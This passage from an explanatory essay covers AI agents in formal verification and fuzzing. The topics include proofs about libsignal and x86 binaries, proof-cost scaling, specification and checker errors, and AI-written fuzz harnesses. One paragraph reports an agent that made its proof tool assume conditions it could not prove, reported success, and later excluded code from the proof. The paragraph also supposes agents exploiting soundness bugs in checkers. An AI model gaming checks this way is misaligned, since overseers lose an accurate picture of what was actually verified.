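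Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that reads data in pieces. When a program asks for some bytes, the library compares the request with the total size of the data instead of the amount still unread. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, when the two amounts are equal, so the proof of memory safety succeeds. A real program might have 64 bytes of data and ask for 40 bytes twice. Only 24 are left the second time, but the library copies 40 and so reads 16 bytes past the end, which is the same kind of error as Heartbleed.

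They wrote this example to make the point, so it doesn't show how often such flaws remain in the 123 libraries, but it does show why calling a library "verified" is misleading when the theorem covers only one way of using it. They propose harnesses that can run any permitted sequence of calls, depending on the input, and have released such harnesses for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses will be harder to write because they have to cover sequences of any length.

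### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind tried to prove much more about a single important library, libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the library's machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design that most phones use.

An agent wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance, because there was no harness from which to generate them automatically. A team of other agents then wrote the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

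The theorems cover two parts of Signal's protocol. In the handshake, two devices agree on their first shared key by a method designed to resist future quantum computers. After that, a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. The agents proved four properties:

- handshake secrecy: an outsider cannot learn the first shared key
- authentication: the other party really is who they appear to be
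- forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages
- post-compromise security: the conversation can become secure again after such a theft

A program could violate any of these without a single memory error, for instance by reusing an old key. The proofs therefore rule out logic flaws that a proof that the program doesn't crash would miss. Chaudhuri and colleagues give both symbolic and computational proofs. The symbolic proofs assume the encryption is unbreakable and check for mistakes in how the protocol uses it. The computational proofs are more realistic because they consider an attacker with limited computing power who might try to break the encryption itself.

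The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the proof at "over three million lines". The agents' work rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, or one trusted line for about every 250 lines of proof. Those 26,000 lines would fill a long book, and an error in them could make a theorem prove less than it seems to.

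These are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the agents worked on a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, not on the whole library. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) as other exclusions. An attacker who takes over the phone can still read the messages.

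According to VPNLab.io, the proof revealed no new flaws in the parts it covered. Signal's users therefore gain more confidence in code that apparently already worked. The larger benefit may come later, if agents can check each new version before release.

Microsoft is using proofs for new code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes writing new algorithms in safe Rust and then verifying them in Lean. The programmers can design such code with the proof in mind, while the agents working on libsignal had to work with a program that was already written.

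### Moving to x86

Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, which are much harder to model than RISC-V. On October 30, 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof covering a complete run of an x86 Linux program built with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The project combined AI models with guidance from human experts and had started only in mid-September, according to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026).

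Much of the difficulty comes before the program's own code starts. During startup, a plain C program using glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many different instructions as the RISC-V version with a simpler C library. For example, the simple version of a function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimized for speed.

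The theorem covers the program from launch to exit and guarantees that every run reaching the main code ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash during startup but limits what it can do before crashing. It assumes the processor model in Zellic's test machine, a system that doesn't refuse requests for memory, and no interference from outside. The program is single-threaded and has its libraries built in, as in Anthropic's study. Zellic has shown that proofs about realistic x86 programs are possible, but not yet that agents can produce them for a hundred libraries.

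### How far proof writing favors defenders

Attackers can write proofs too. A finished proof is of little use to them, but a failed attempt can reveal a flaw. In the array example, the proof with `i <= n` failed at exactly the input that triggers the flaw, and Claude's attempts uncovered hundreds of bugs in real libraries. Even a list of targets that the agents could not prove might suggest where to look, although many proofs probably fail because they are difficult and not because the code is wrong. An attacker who wants only one flaw would probably do better to have AI look for it directly than to write hundreds of thousands of lines of proof. Defenders still need to keep failed proofs private until they have fixed the flaws those proofs reveal.

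Within its limits, a proof of memory safety rules out all memory-safety flaws. A proof about a fuzzing harness proves less, because it covers only the parts of the program that the harness uses.

The benefit also applies only to the version of the code that was verified. A memory-safe language automatically prevents many future mistakes, but after a developer changes verified code, someone has to regenerate the theorem and repair or replace the proof. This difference will matter less if that work becomes practical to do at every update.

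If the agents prove existing code correct without changing it, there is no deployment lag, because users are already running the proven code. This requires proofs about the programs people run, which is why the slow work on x86 matters. When a proof attempt finds a bug, the fix has to reach users like any other patch.

Companies that cannot afford to verify their own systems may benefit from Anthropic's proofs about 123 shared libraries. A hospital's old custom software has no outside sponsor for such proofs, and it often lacks a harness from which to generate a theorem.

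Attackers who can no longer use memory flaws will turn to other kinds, most obviously logic flaws. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such flaws rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. It tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best, which helps defenders with few experts but also helps attackers. The proofs about Signal show that verification can rule out logic flaws too, but they needed specifications written for that one protocol, which no existing fuzzing harness could have supplied.

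## What proofs cost and what they do not cover

Before AI agents, the usual example of how much work it takes to prove real software correct was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart from one another). In 2009 its developers announced a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification says. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long.

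People usually put the effort to verify the seL4 kernel at 20 person-years. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) points out that much of this went into reusable proof libraries and tools, which leaves 11 person-years for seL4 itself. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian institute that ran the project, put the cost at $6 million. Donaldson (2026) recounts in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that adding one feature to the kernel also took about a person-year of extra proof work.

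### Does the cost grow with the square of the code?

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses seL4 to estimate what larger programs would cost. If a program of L lines took P person-years, then a program of n lines should take

E(n) = P × (n / L)²

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines of code. If effort grows with the square of program length, a program ten times as long would take a hundred times as much work, and Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years.

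The formula also gives the largest program that a budget can cover. With a budget of B person-years and AI that makes the work s times faster, it is

n = L × √(s × B / P)

For a very large project, the essay suggests a budget of 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort it took to write Linux. That is enough to verify a program of about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. Because program length grows with the square root of effort, even a hundredfold speed-up only makes the largest program ten times as long.

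The evidence that proof effort grows with the square of code size is thin. It combines three findings, mostly from seL4: the specification grew in proportion to the code, the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved, and effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof. The second finding comes from Matichuk, Murray and colleagues' *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015). They measured 15,018 lemmas, the small theorems that make up a larger proof, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

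The lemmas, though numerous, came from only six projects, four of them parts of seL4. The pattern was usually much weaker until the researchers discounted definitions that the proofs never used. A later study of a whole archive of proofs found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, though most of the best fits were proofs about software. Extending the pattern from single lemmas to programs of a million lines is also a big extrapolation.

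The cost of a proof also depends on whether engineers can divide the program. *Benchmarking Crimes* notes that splitting a specification of size S into k independent modules reduces the cost from S² to k × (S/k)², or S²/k. The table compares the two cases for the same budget, with modules as large as seL4.

| Speed-up from AI | Largest program, proved as one piece | Largest program, in independent 10,000-line modules |
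|---|---|---|
| None | 190,000 lines | 3.75 million lines |
| 10 times | 610,000 lines | 37.5 million lines |
| 100 times | 1.9 million lines | 375 million lines |

The right-hand column is too optimistic because it leaves out the work of proving that the modules fit together. According to *Benchmarking Crimes*, dividing seL4 into modules probably would not have made it much cheaper to verify, since almost everything in a microkernel depends on everything else. seL4 is therefore a poor guide to software that can be divided into largely independent modules. Whether verifying something the size of Linux is absurd or merely very expensive depends more on how well it can be divided this way than on how good the AI is.

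### What the 2026 projects show

Two recent projects are close enough to seL4 in size to compare with the formula. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The formula predicts almost 9 person-years. The two researchers and their agents took 102 days, including building their proof framework, so they spent at most a little over half a person-year, at least a sixteenfold speed-up. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers.

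*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that turns programs into machine code while they run. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, and the formula predicts more than 8 person-years for that size. One researcher directed agents that wrote the engine and the proof in 29 days, roughly a hundred times faster. The comparison overstates AI's advantage, though, because the proof shows only that the engine never crashes, which is much less than the developers of seL4 proved.

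*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* described speed-ups of three to ten times as most plausible over the next few years, unless somebody made a major push. Both projects have already exceeded that forecast.

AI agents have broken the link between the length of a proof and the human effort it takes. They wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof for xv6, nearly eight times as many as people wrote by hand for seL4, a larger kernel. Neither xv6 nor the engine in Ebner's project is larger than seL4, so they don't really test whether proof length grows with the square of code size. In Ebner's project, the ratio of proof to code rose from 45:1 to 75:1 as the engine grew, but the rise came from proving the engine a second time, for x86 processors. On RISC-V alone, the code grew by nearly a quarter and the proof by only about a seventh. This is one project over a few weeks,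 so it is weak evidence either way.

A larger example fits the modular column better. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. Under the formula, a single program of that size would take 1,200 person-years. Supervising three of the modules took 16 hours. But the software is a collection of separate pieces, and for most of them the proofs show only that run-time errors, such as overflows, cannot occur. Philipp's estimate that supervision takes 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand rests on one comparison, six hours against a junior developer's six weeks.

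Maintaining proofs also takes less work now. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proofs to a new version of xv6 26 times, and the typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12 hours, because the new code contained an extra check and the specification had to change. Most of these updates only shifted addresses, so they can't be fairly compared with the feature that took seL4's developers a year.

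A proof can even offset some of the effort it requires. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents that kept optimizing a verified compression program and had to restore the proof after every change. The final program compressed a 212 MB test collection in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, although other libraries were still faster. Engineers can let agents try risky optimizations if the proof will expose any that lose data.

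### When the specification is wrong

A proof that is easy to produce is useful only if it proves the right theorem. It assumes that its specification, machine model and proof checker are correct, and these make up its trusted base. For xv6, the main theorem's meaning depends on about 4,600 lines of the researchers' definitions and 21,000 lines describing the processor. That is far less to review than 1.6 million lines of proof, but the checker can't detect mistakes in the definitions or the processor description.

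*Benchmarking Crimes* uses sorting to show how easily a specification falls short. If the specification requires only that the output be as long as the input and in increasing order, a program that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. If it also requires every output number to occur in the input, a program could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification has to require that each number occurs equally often in the input and the output.

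Experts make such mistakes in real software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. Philipp's agents made one too. In code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys, and every proof still passed because nobody had specified the formula. The opening handshake with another SSH program also worked, so the mistake was discovered only when the first encrypted packet failed.

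A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions can never hold. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The systems received a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One system made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean accepts the false step as proved. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

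Kaashoek and Zeldovich wanted to prove that xv6's files survive a power failure, but they nearly accepted a theorem that assumed the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither of them had read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

Another problem is that nobody ever wrote down everything established software should do. A formal-methods researcher argued on an online forum in August 2026 that many of the intentions behind such software survive only in old emails, issue threads and similar places. An agent that rewrites or specifies a program from its code won't know about them, so it may specify a bug as intended behavior or drop behavior that users depend on.

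Trying to prove a program correct exposes many specification errors. While verifying seL4, NICTA found about 150 bugs in the specification and 160 in the C code. Proof attempts catch errors when the code and the specification disagree, but if one agent writes both from the same misreading of a standard, they will agree and the proof will succeed. Philipp therefore also relied on outside checks, such as official test values and programs written by other people.

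One response is to reuse specifications. If many projects share a description of a processor or a file format, experts can justify the time to review it carefully, and each new user may find mistakes that the others missed. Ebner reused the RISC-V description and part of the setup from the xv6 project. But an error in a shared specification would affect everyone who relied on it.

Another approach is to prove a generic property that needs no knowledge of what the program is for. The obvious example is that the program never crashes, and Anthropic's proofs from fuzzing harnesses mostly depend on this property. But Ebner notes that a program can write to the wrong object in memory without crashing, as long as it has permission to write there. His proof rules out most such errors along the way, but the theorem itself doesn't guarantee their absence. Anthropic's method closes part of this gap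 by using AddressSanitizer.

### When the model differs from the machine

Even a perfect specification describes only a model of the machine, which may leave out things that real machines do. To compare their model with reality, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real RISC-V chip and a simulated processor, though not every test could run on all three. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but their model disk handled requests in order while the emulated one sometimes didn't, so they had to correct the model and part of the proof. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V description that let one processor core restore a memory mapping that another had just removed.

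The first published version of the xv6 proof was complete and machine-checked, but it did not account for how a processor may keep old instructions in a cache after the memory behind them has changed. Once the researchers modeled this, they found a bug that could let xv6 run leftover instructions from an earlier program.

Ebner had a similar experience. The agent that wrote the proof had also written the model of Linux, and the model hid two bugs in the engine. The engine never checked whether a request to clear the instruction cache had worked, and it assumed that memory addresses would stay below a certain limit. The bugs surfaced after Ebner asked a different agent how strong the safety claim was. He recommends making such a review routine, which seems right given how little effort this one took.

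Proofs used to leave out concurrency as a rule. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists concurrent programs among the hard cases and notes that the multi-core version of seL4 remained unverified for this reason. The xv6 proof covers eight cores running at once, with interrupts and a disk that writes to memory independently of the processor. Although xv6 is a small kernel, the proof shows that verifying concurrent code is now feasible.

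Attackers can still steal secrets from verified software through leaks that its proofs don't cover. A correct encryption routine can leak its key if it takes slightly longer for some keys than for others, and a proof about its results won't show this. Philipp measured running times instead, which can reveal a leak but can't prove that none exists. Ebner's model leaves out attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what comes next and leaves traces of the guess. The theorem about xv6 doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets.

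Some old languages have no adequate model to start from. Banks and governments still run a lot of COBOL, but each vendor added its own extensions, so the same program can behave differently on different systems. Researchers who tried to define the language precisely in the 1990s admitted that their result applied to only 40% of it.

### When the checker is wrong

A proof also depends on the software that checks it, which can have soundness bugs, meaning flaws that make it accept a false claim. In the same August 2026 post, the formal-methods researcher reported using an AI model built for security work to search five popular tools for these bugs. The search turned up confirmed soundness bugs in four of them: z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus. The model found none in ACL2. The Rocq result matters here because Anthropic's library proofs and the original xv6 proof both rely on Rocq.

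The post gives no details about the bugs, so it is hard to say how serious they are. It doesn't report that anyone's proof about real software turned out to be false. Donaldson has found soundness bugs in commercial tools that companies rely on when they approve hardware designs, but he writes that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous such bugs are. A soundness bug in a checker does harm only if the program being checked is already flawed and the attempted proof happens to trigger the bug.

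That used to be an unlikely accident, because human experts don't normally look for ways to trick their own tools, as AI agents sometimes do. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some conditions, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After he forbade this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. An agent under enough pressure to finish might also find and use a soundness bug. None of these sources reports a case of this, but the risk is greater than when people wrote the proofs.

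There are good defenses against errors in the proof tools. Proof assistants depend only on their small kernels, whereas tools such as z3 search for answers automatically with much more code, so more can go wrong. De Moura told Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that two of Lean's independent checkers are now themselves verified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich went further and had an agent move their entire development from Rocq to Lean, so a false step would now have to get past two unrelated systems. The move also exposed an error in the software that translates the processor description into Lean.

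The checker therefore looks like the least worrying of the three parts of the trusted base. Every concrete failure described above came from the model or from a missing or mistaken specification. The verified zlib in which kirancodes found an overflow in Lean's runtime also fits this pattern, because its other flaw was a denial-of-service bug that no specification had ruled out.

### Has the bottleneck moved?

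Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but others have reached similar ones. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but not, by itself, easier to trust. Donaldson thinks that reviewing and testing specifications is now more important than ever.

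seL4's main specification, which describes what the kernel should do, took about four person-months and the proof took 11 person-years, so the specification was about 3% of the combined effort. If AI cut the proof effort a hundredfold and changed nothing else, the proof would take a little over one person-month and the specification would be three quarters of the work. AI can draft specifications too, but somebody still has to check that they describe the intended behavior.

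How much this matters depends on the property being proved. Ebner's proof that an engine never crashes required few decisions about what the engine should do. It took about 180 prompts over four weeks, and 68 of them were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to define what a whole operating system should do, and their 6,058 prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. For memory safety, where one specification serves almost any program, the limits are now mostly computing power and the quality of the machine models. For logic flaws, the bottleneck has moved to finding someone who knows what the software is supposed to do, and for old software that person may have left years ago.

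## Writing fuzzing harnesses

Fuzzing is easier to apply to old software than proof, because nobody has to write down everything the program should do. A fuzzer only needs a harness and a way to notice failures. But it can't test code that no harness reaches, and writing a good harness takes skill. FuzzingBrain, a research team at Texas A&M University, has AI agents that write a harness in about half an hour, and it estimates that a person needs one or two days to write one.

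### How a fuzzer explores a program

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided. The compiler adds markers to the program so that the fuzzer can track which parts of the code each input runs. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, and changes one at random, for example by flipping a bit or deleting some bytes. If the changed input runs code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and later changes it further. Otherwise it discards the input.

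Suppose a file has to begin with four particular bytes, and the program checks them one at a time. A blind guess has a 1 in 256⁴ chance, about 1 in 4.3 billion, of getting all four right. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input with the right first byte, because that input reaches the second check. It needs about 256 tries for each byte, or roughly a thousand in all, if it always changes the right byte. In practice it needs more, but far fewer than 4.3 billion.

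Once the fuzzer has reached everything the harness makes easy to reach, more computing power hardly helps. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes running Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, against 54 vulnerabilities. Jazzer triggered 8 of them with 3 processor cores in 12 hours, and 8 with 50 cores in 24 hours, which is about 33 times as much computing. On half the targets, Jazzer reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes.

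### When the harness is wrong

Here is a harness for a simple library that reads records from a file. The fuzzer calls it again and again with different `data`.

```
function test_one_input(data):
    parser = new_parser()
    record = parse_record(parser, data, length(data))
    if record is valid:
        decode_fields(record)
        free_record(record)
    free_parser(parser)
```

If the programmer writes 64 instead of `length(data)`, the library may read past the end of any input shorter than 64 bytes. AddressSanitizer will then report a memory error inside `parse_record`. The harness caused this error by giving the wrong length, but the report looks like one for a real flaw in the library.

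If the programmer instead leaves out `decode_fields`, the harness still compiles, runs without crashing and may cover all of `parse_record`. But the fuzzer won't find a flaw in `decode_fields`, however long it runs.

Both mistakes occur in real harnesses. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written harness for the video library libaom that chose between two image formats at random but always allocated only enough memory for the smaller one. When it chose the larger format, the encoder read past the end of that memory, several function calls deep inside the library.

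FuzzingBrain found a shallow harness for libyaml, a library that reads and writes a common configuration file format. The harness was supposed to read some data, write it out again and compare the results. A helper function returned 1 for success, but the harness treated 1 as failure and quit after the first item. OSS-Fuzz had been using the harness for years, but about half of its code had never run. Adding one character raised coverage from 166 edges (jumps between blocks of code) to 2,479.

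That harness came from an audit in which an AI agent checked 586 harnesses from 70 projects. Maintainers or other experienced contributors had written most of the harnesses. The agent found 53 faulty ones, and maintainers confirmed 45. The audit cost about $720. One faulty harness called OpenSSL's functions in the wrong order. The fuzzer found a low-severity memory flaw within seconds of the correction, in encryption code more than 25 years old. Faults like these also matter for Anthropic's proofs from fuzzing harnesses, because a theorem about a harness that quits early covers very little of the library.

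### Google's early AI harnesses

In August 2023, Google reported that OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of a project's code on average. The company had begun using a language model to write more harnesses. Software identified poorly tested code, prompted the model to write a harness for it and sent any compiler errors back to the model. At first the harnesses didn't compile, but after Google revised the prompts, projects gained between 1.5% and 31% coverage. In tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML, the share of lines covered rose from 38% to 69%.

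By November 2024, the model was also running the harnesses, fixing obvious mistakes and investigating crashes. Google reported that the harnesses had reached more than 370,000 new lines of code in 272 projects and exposed 26 vulnerabilities. One of these, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes no existing human-written harness could have found it. Another bug was in a function of the cJSON library that a human-written harness already tested, but running a line of code once doesn't test it under every setting.

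False alarms were a serious weakness of AI-written harnesses. In *FalseCrashReducer*, Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Google's system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, on 1,555 functions and got 4,835 crashes, about 70% of them false alarms. The system often targets functions deep inside a library, which rely on other code to check their inputs first. They added an agent that works out what a function requires before another agent writes the harness, which reduced crashes by 2% to 8%. A second new agent checks how the rest of the program calls the function to judge whether the crash could happen in normal use, and this cut reported crashes by 57% to 61%.

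### How agents write harnesses now

Newer systems follow the same basic loop, but their agents study the library more carefully before writing anything. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes QuartetFuzz, which grew out of the FuzzingBrain team's work for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The team's system in that competition, described in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), came fourth.

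An agent first looks for features worth testing, such as "parse a PNG image", and for public functions that lead to them. It ranks each starting function f by a danger score:

danger(f) = Σ unsafe(g) / d(f, g)

The sum covers every function g that f can reach within 20 calls. unsafe(g) is the number of risky memory operations in g, and d(f, g) is the number of calls from f to g. If f directly calls a function with 6 risky operations, and another function with 10 is five calls away, f scores 6/1 + 10/5 = 8. A function scores higher when a fuzzer can easily reach risky code through it.

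A second agent works out the library's rules, such as which function to call first and which code has to free the memory. It reads the documentation and existing code that uses the library, and must cite a file and line for every rule. A third agent then writes the harness, compiles it and fixes any errors.

Next, this agent tries to break its own harness. It writes inputs that target the mistakes it rates as most likely and uses a debugger to check that the inputs reach the intended function. If the harness is at fault, the agent repairs it and tries again. It then fuzzes the library for ten minutes and measures coverage.

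Sheng and colleagues tested QuartetFuzz by removing 100 good human-written harnesses and having it write replacements. It produced 96 that worked, at an average cost of $1.65. Their average coverage matched that of the originals, 17.7% of lines in ten-minute runs without seeds. OSS-Fuzz-Gen, using the same language model, produced 64 working harnesses. QuartetFuzz's extra steps helped, since it produced only 84 when the agent didn't attack its own harness and 83 when no agent researched the library's rules.

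FuzzAgent, built by Lyu and colleagues, focuses more on improving harnesses after the first run. In one test on zlib, a harness called the compression function but never supplied an optional file header, so no input could reach the code that handles headers. FuzzAgent identified the untested branch and the function that sets the header, and its agents added the missing call.

FuzzAgent also builds the library and collects seeds. It did this without human help for all 20 C and C++ libraries in the test, for an average of $3.17 in language-model fees, and covered 45% more branches than the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports a smaller test on seven target functions from six Java libraries. The generated harnesses were competitive with those in OSS-Fuzz and found several new bugs.

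### CERT Polska's automatic fuzzing system

CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, runs a system called fuzzlab on many projects at once. According to its *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), conventional machine-learning models first rank functions by how likely they are to contain a flaw, using dozens of signals such as how many risky memory operations a function has and how often developers have changed it recently. A language model then writes harnesses for functions near the top of the ranking.

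A fuzzing campaign normally has ten cycles, and harnesses that are still reaching new code get more computing time in the next cycle. If a harness stops making progress within the first 30% of its planned time, the language model receives its coverage history and rewrites it. The model also checks for problems such as build errors. CERT Polska attributes the system's reliability to the model working within a fixed procedure instead of choosing its own next steps.

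In 21 days in April and May 2026, fuzzlab tested 50 open-source projects and produced over 100,000 crashes. Removing duplicates left 696. A language model classified 550 of these as real bugs and 141 as false alarms, so the 550 are only probable bugs. fuzzlab's confirmed findings include a flaw in VirtualBox that could let a program break out of a virtual machine, and one in the web firewall ModSecurity that could let a single request stop a server from responding. The ModSecurity mistake occurred in three files, apparently because a programmer had copied the code. CERT Polska still describes fuzzlab as a proof of concept.

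### Sorting the crashes

According to FuzzingBrain, a night of fuzzing can produce 24,000 crashing inputs, most of which have the same few causes. Many of these crashes aren't caused by flaws in the library being tested. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) found that between 5% and 10% of AI-written harnesses crashed during an hour of fuzzing, and traced these crashes to mistakes in the harnesses.

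FuzzingBrain rechecks the harness code that led to each crash, then tries to reproduce the crash outside the harness with either the library's own command-line program or a new program of about 30 lines that calls only public functions. Finally, it checks the crash against the maintainers' security policy. For example, the data-storage library FlatBuffers tells programmers to run its verifier on untrusted data before reading it, so its maintainers don't count a crash that happens only when a program skips this step.

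| System | What the rate covers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PromeFuzz, tested by Lyu and colleagues | 316 suspected bugs | 99.7% |
| PromptFuzz, tested by Lyu and colleagues | 89 suspected bugs | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen, tested by Amusuo and colleagues | 4,835 crashes | 70% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 suspected bugs | 20% |
| fuzzlab | 691 classified crashes | 20% |
| FuzzingBrain on Chromium | 19 reports with a verdict | 16% |
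| QuartetFuzz | 31 reports with a verdict | 6% |

The table mixes crashes with reports that teams had already filtered, so we can't tell from it which system is best. But FuzzAgent can be compared with PromptFuzz and PromeFuzz, two earlier systems that also use language models to write harnesses, because all three used the same model on the same libraries. FuzzAgent did far better, largely because it examined the program's memory when it crashed.

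FuzzingBrain reports a false-alarm rate of under 5%, but that counts unanswered reports as correct. By the end of April 2026, it had filed 103 reports in 56 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 70. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 29 of QuartetFuzz's 42 reports, rejected 2 and not yet judged 11. The team later wrote 472 harnesses for Chromium and related libraries in two weeks and filed 30 reports, of which maintainers accepted 16 and rejected 3. One rejected report described a real crash, but an attacker would have needed control of a file that Chrome's JavaScript engine treats as trusted.

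### Do harnesses still matter?

AI models can now find flaws by reading code, as Neel Mehta found Heartbleed, which raises the question of whether harnesses are still as necessary. The best comparison of the two approaches is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero. It compares two tools that Google runs on new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep uses a language model to review each day's changes and write a test case for any bug it finds.

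From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that developers later fixed, and Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the bugs were found by both tools. Groß thinks this figure is probably too low, and in separate experiments the overlap was roughly 60%. Even at 60%, each tool finds many vulnerabilities that the other misses, so he recommends using both. Fuzzilli was built for JavaScript engines, though, and a hastily written harness for an ordinary library would probably compare less well with a model like BigSleep.

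Evidence from curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, also suggests that fuzzing misses many bugs that other methods can find. Its developers fuzz it constantly, yet *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), written by its lead developer, describes a large and continuing flow of AI-generated reports, most of them now of good quality.

A research group called Forall R&D got funding to test whether AI could make fuzzing far more powerful by continually improving harnesses while the fuzzer runs, according to a brief comment on the August 2026 forum post that also reported the soundness bugs. The comment reports a negative result but gives no details of the experiment, so it is hard to say how general the result is. Feedback does have some value, because FuzzAgent covered 18.5% fewer branches when Lyu and colleagues removed the part that analyzes coverage. The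 gain in coverage is moderate, though, and doesn't necessarily mean finding many more serious flaws.

Writing harnesses is also becoming a routine capability of general AI agents. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how one of OpenAI's models, without step-by-step instructions, wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points in zlib. The model also compiled special versions of the library to reach code that the normal version leaves out.

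Harnesses will probably matter less for the first search for bugs in an old codebase, where a model can read the code directly. They should remain useful for checking later changes, because a fuzzer can run a finished harness on every new version without the cost of having a language model read the code again.

### Who gains more from better harnesses?

Attackers can write harnesses for open-source code too. QuartetFuzz and FuzzAgent are both public, and a cost of a few dollars per library won't deter a criminal. Attackers can also ignore doubtful crashes and look for one that is clearly useful, while a defender who does the same may leave a real flaw open.

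Defenders do better with private code because outsiders may have only the finished program to test, without the source code that these agents rely on. Defenders' other big advantage is that they can test code before release. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a change to V8 within a few hours. If developers fix a flaw before release, users never receive it and there is no deployment lag. Flaws in released software still need patches, and a leaked crash report would give attackers an input that triggers the flaw. Harness writing therefore favors defenders fairly clearly in code still under development, but much less in old public code.

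Fuzzing removes flaws one at a time, so it lacks the main advantage of a proof or a memory-safe language, which can rule out whole classes of flaws. A maintained harness can still catch new flaws in the same code later. Stenberg gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on curl. This suggests that fixing what these tools find also removes flaws attackers would have found.

Small projects can afford this kind of testing, since OSS-Fuzz is free and the harnesses are cheap, but their maintainers' time is scarcer. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days and that reports rarely include a fix, although the fix is usually quick. When Sheng and colleagues asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-written harnesses, 58% never replied and 10% refused. The main concern among those who answered was false alarms from earlier automated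 tools.

If fuzzing removes the easy memory flaws, attackers can turn to mistakes that don't make a program crash. A harness can catch some of these, but only if its author wrote a check for them. For example, the libyaml harness would have stopped if the data changed between reading and writing, but most harnesses don't check whether a user should be allowed to see a file.

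## Translating C into memory-safe languages

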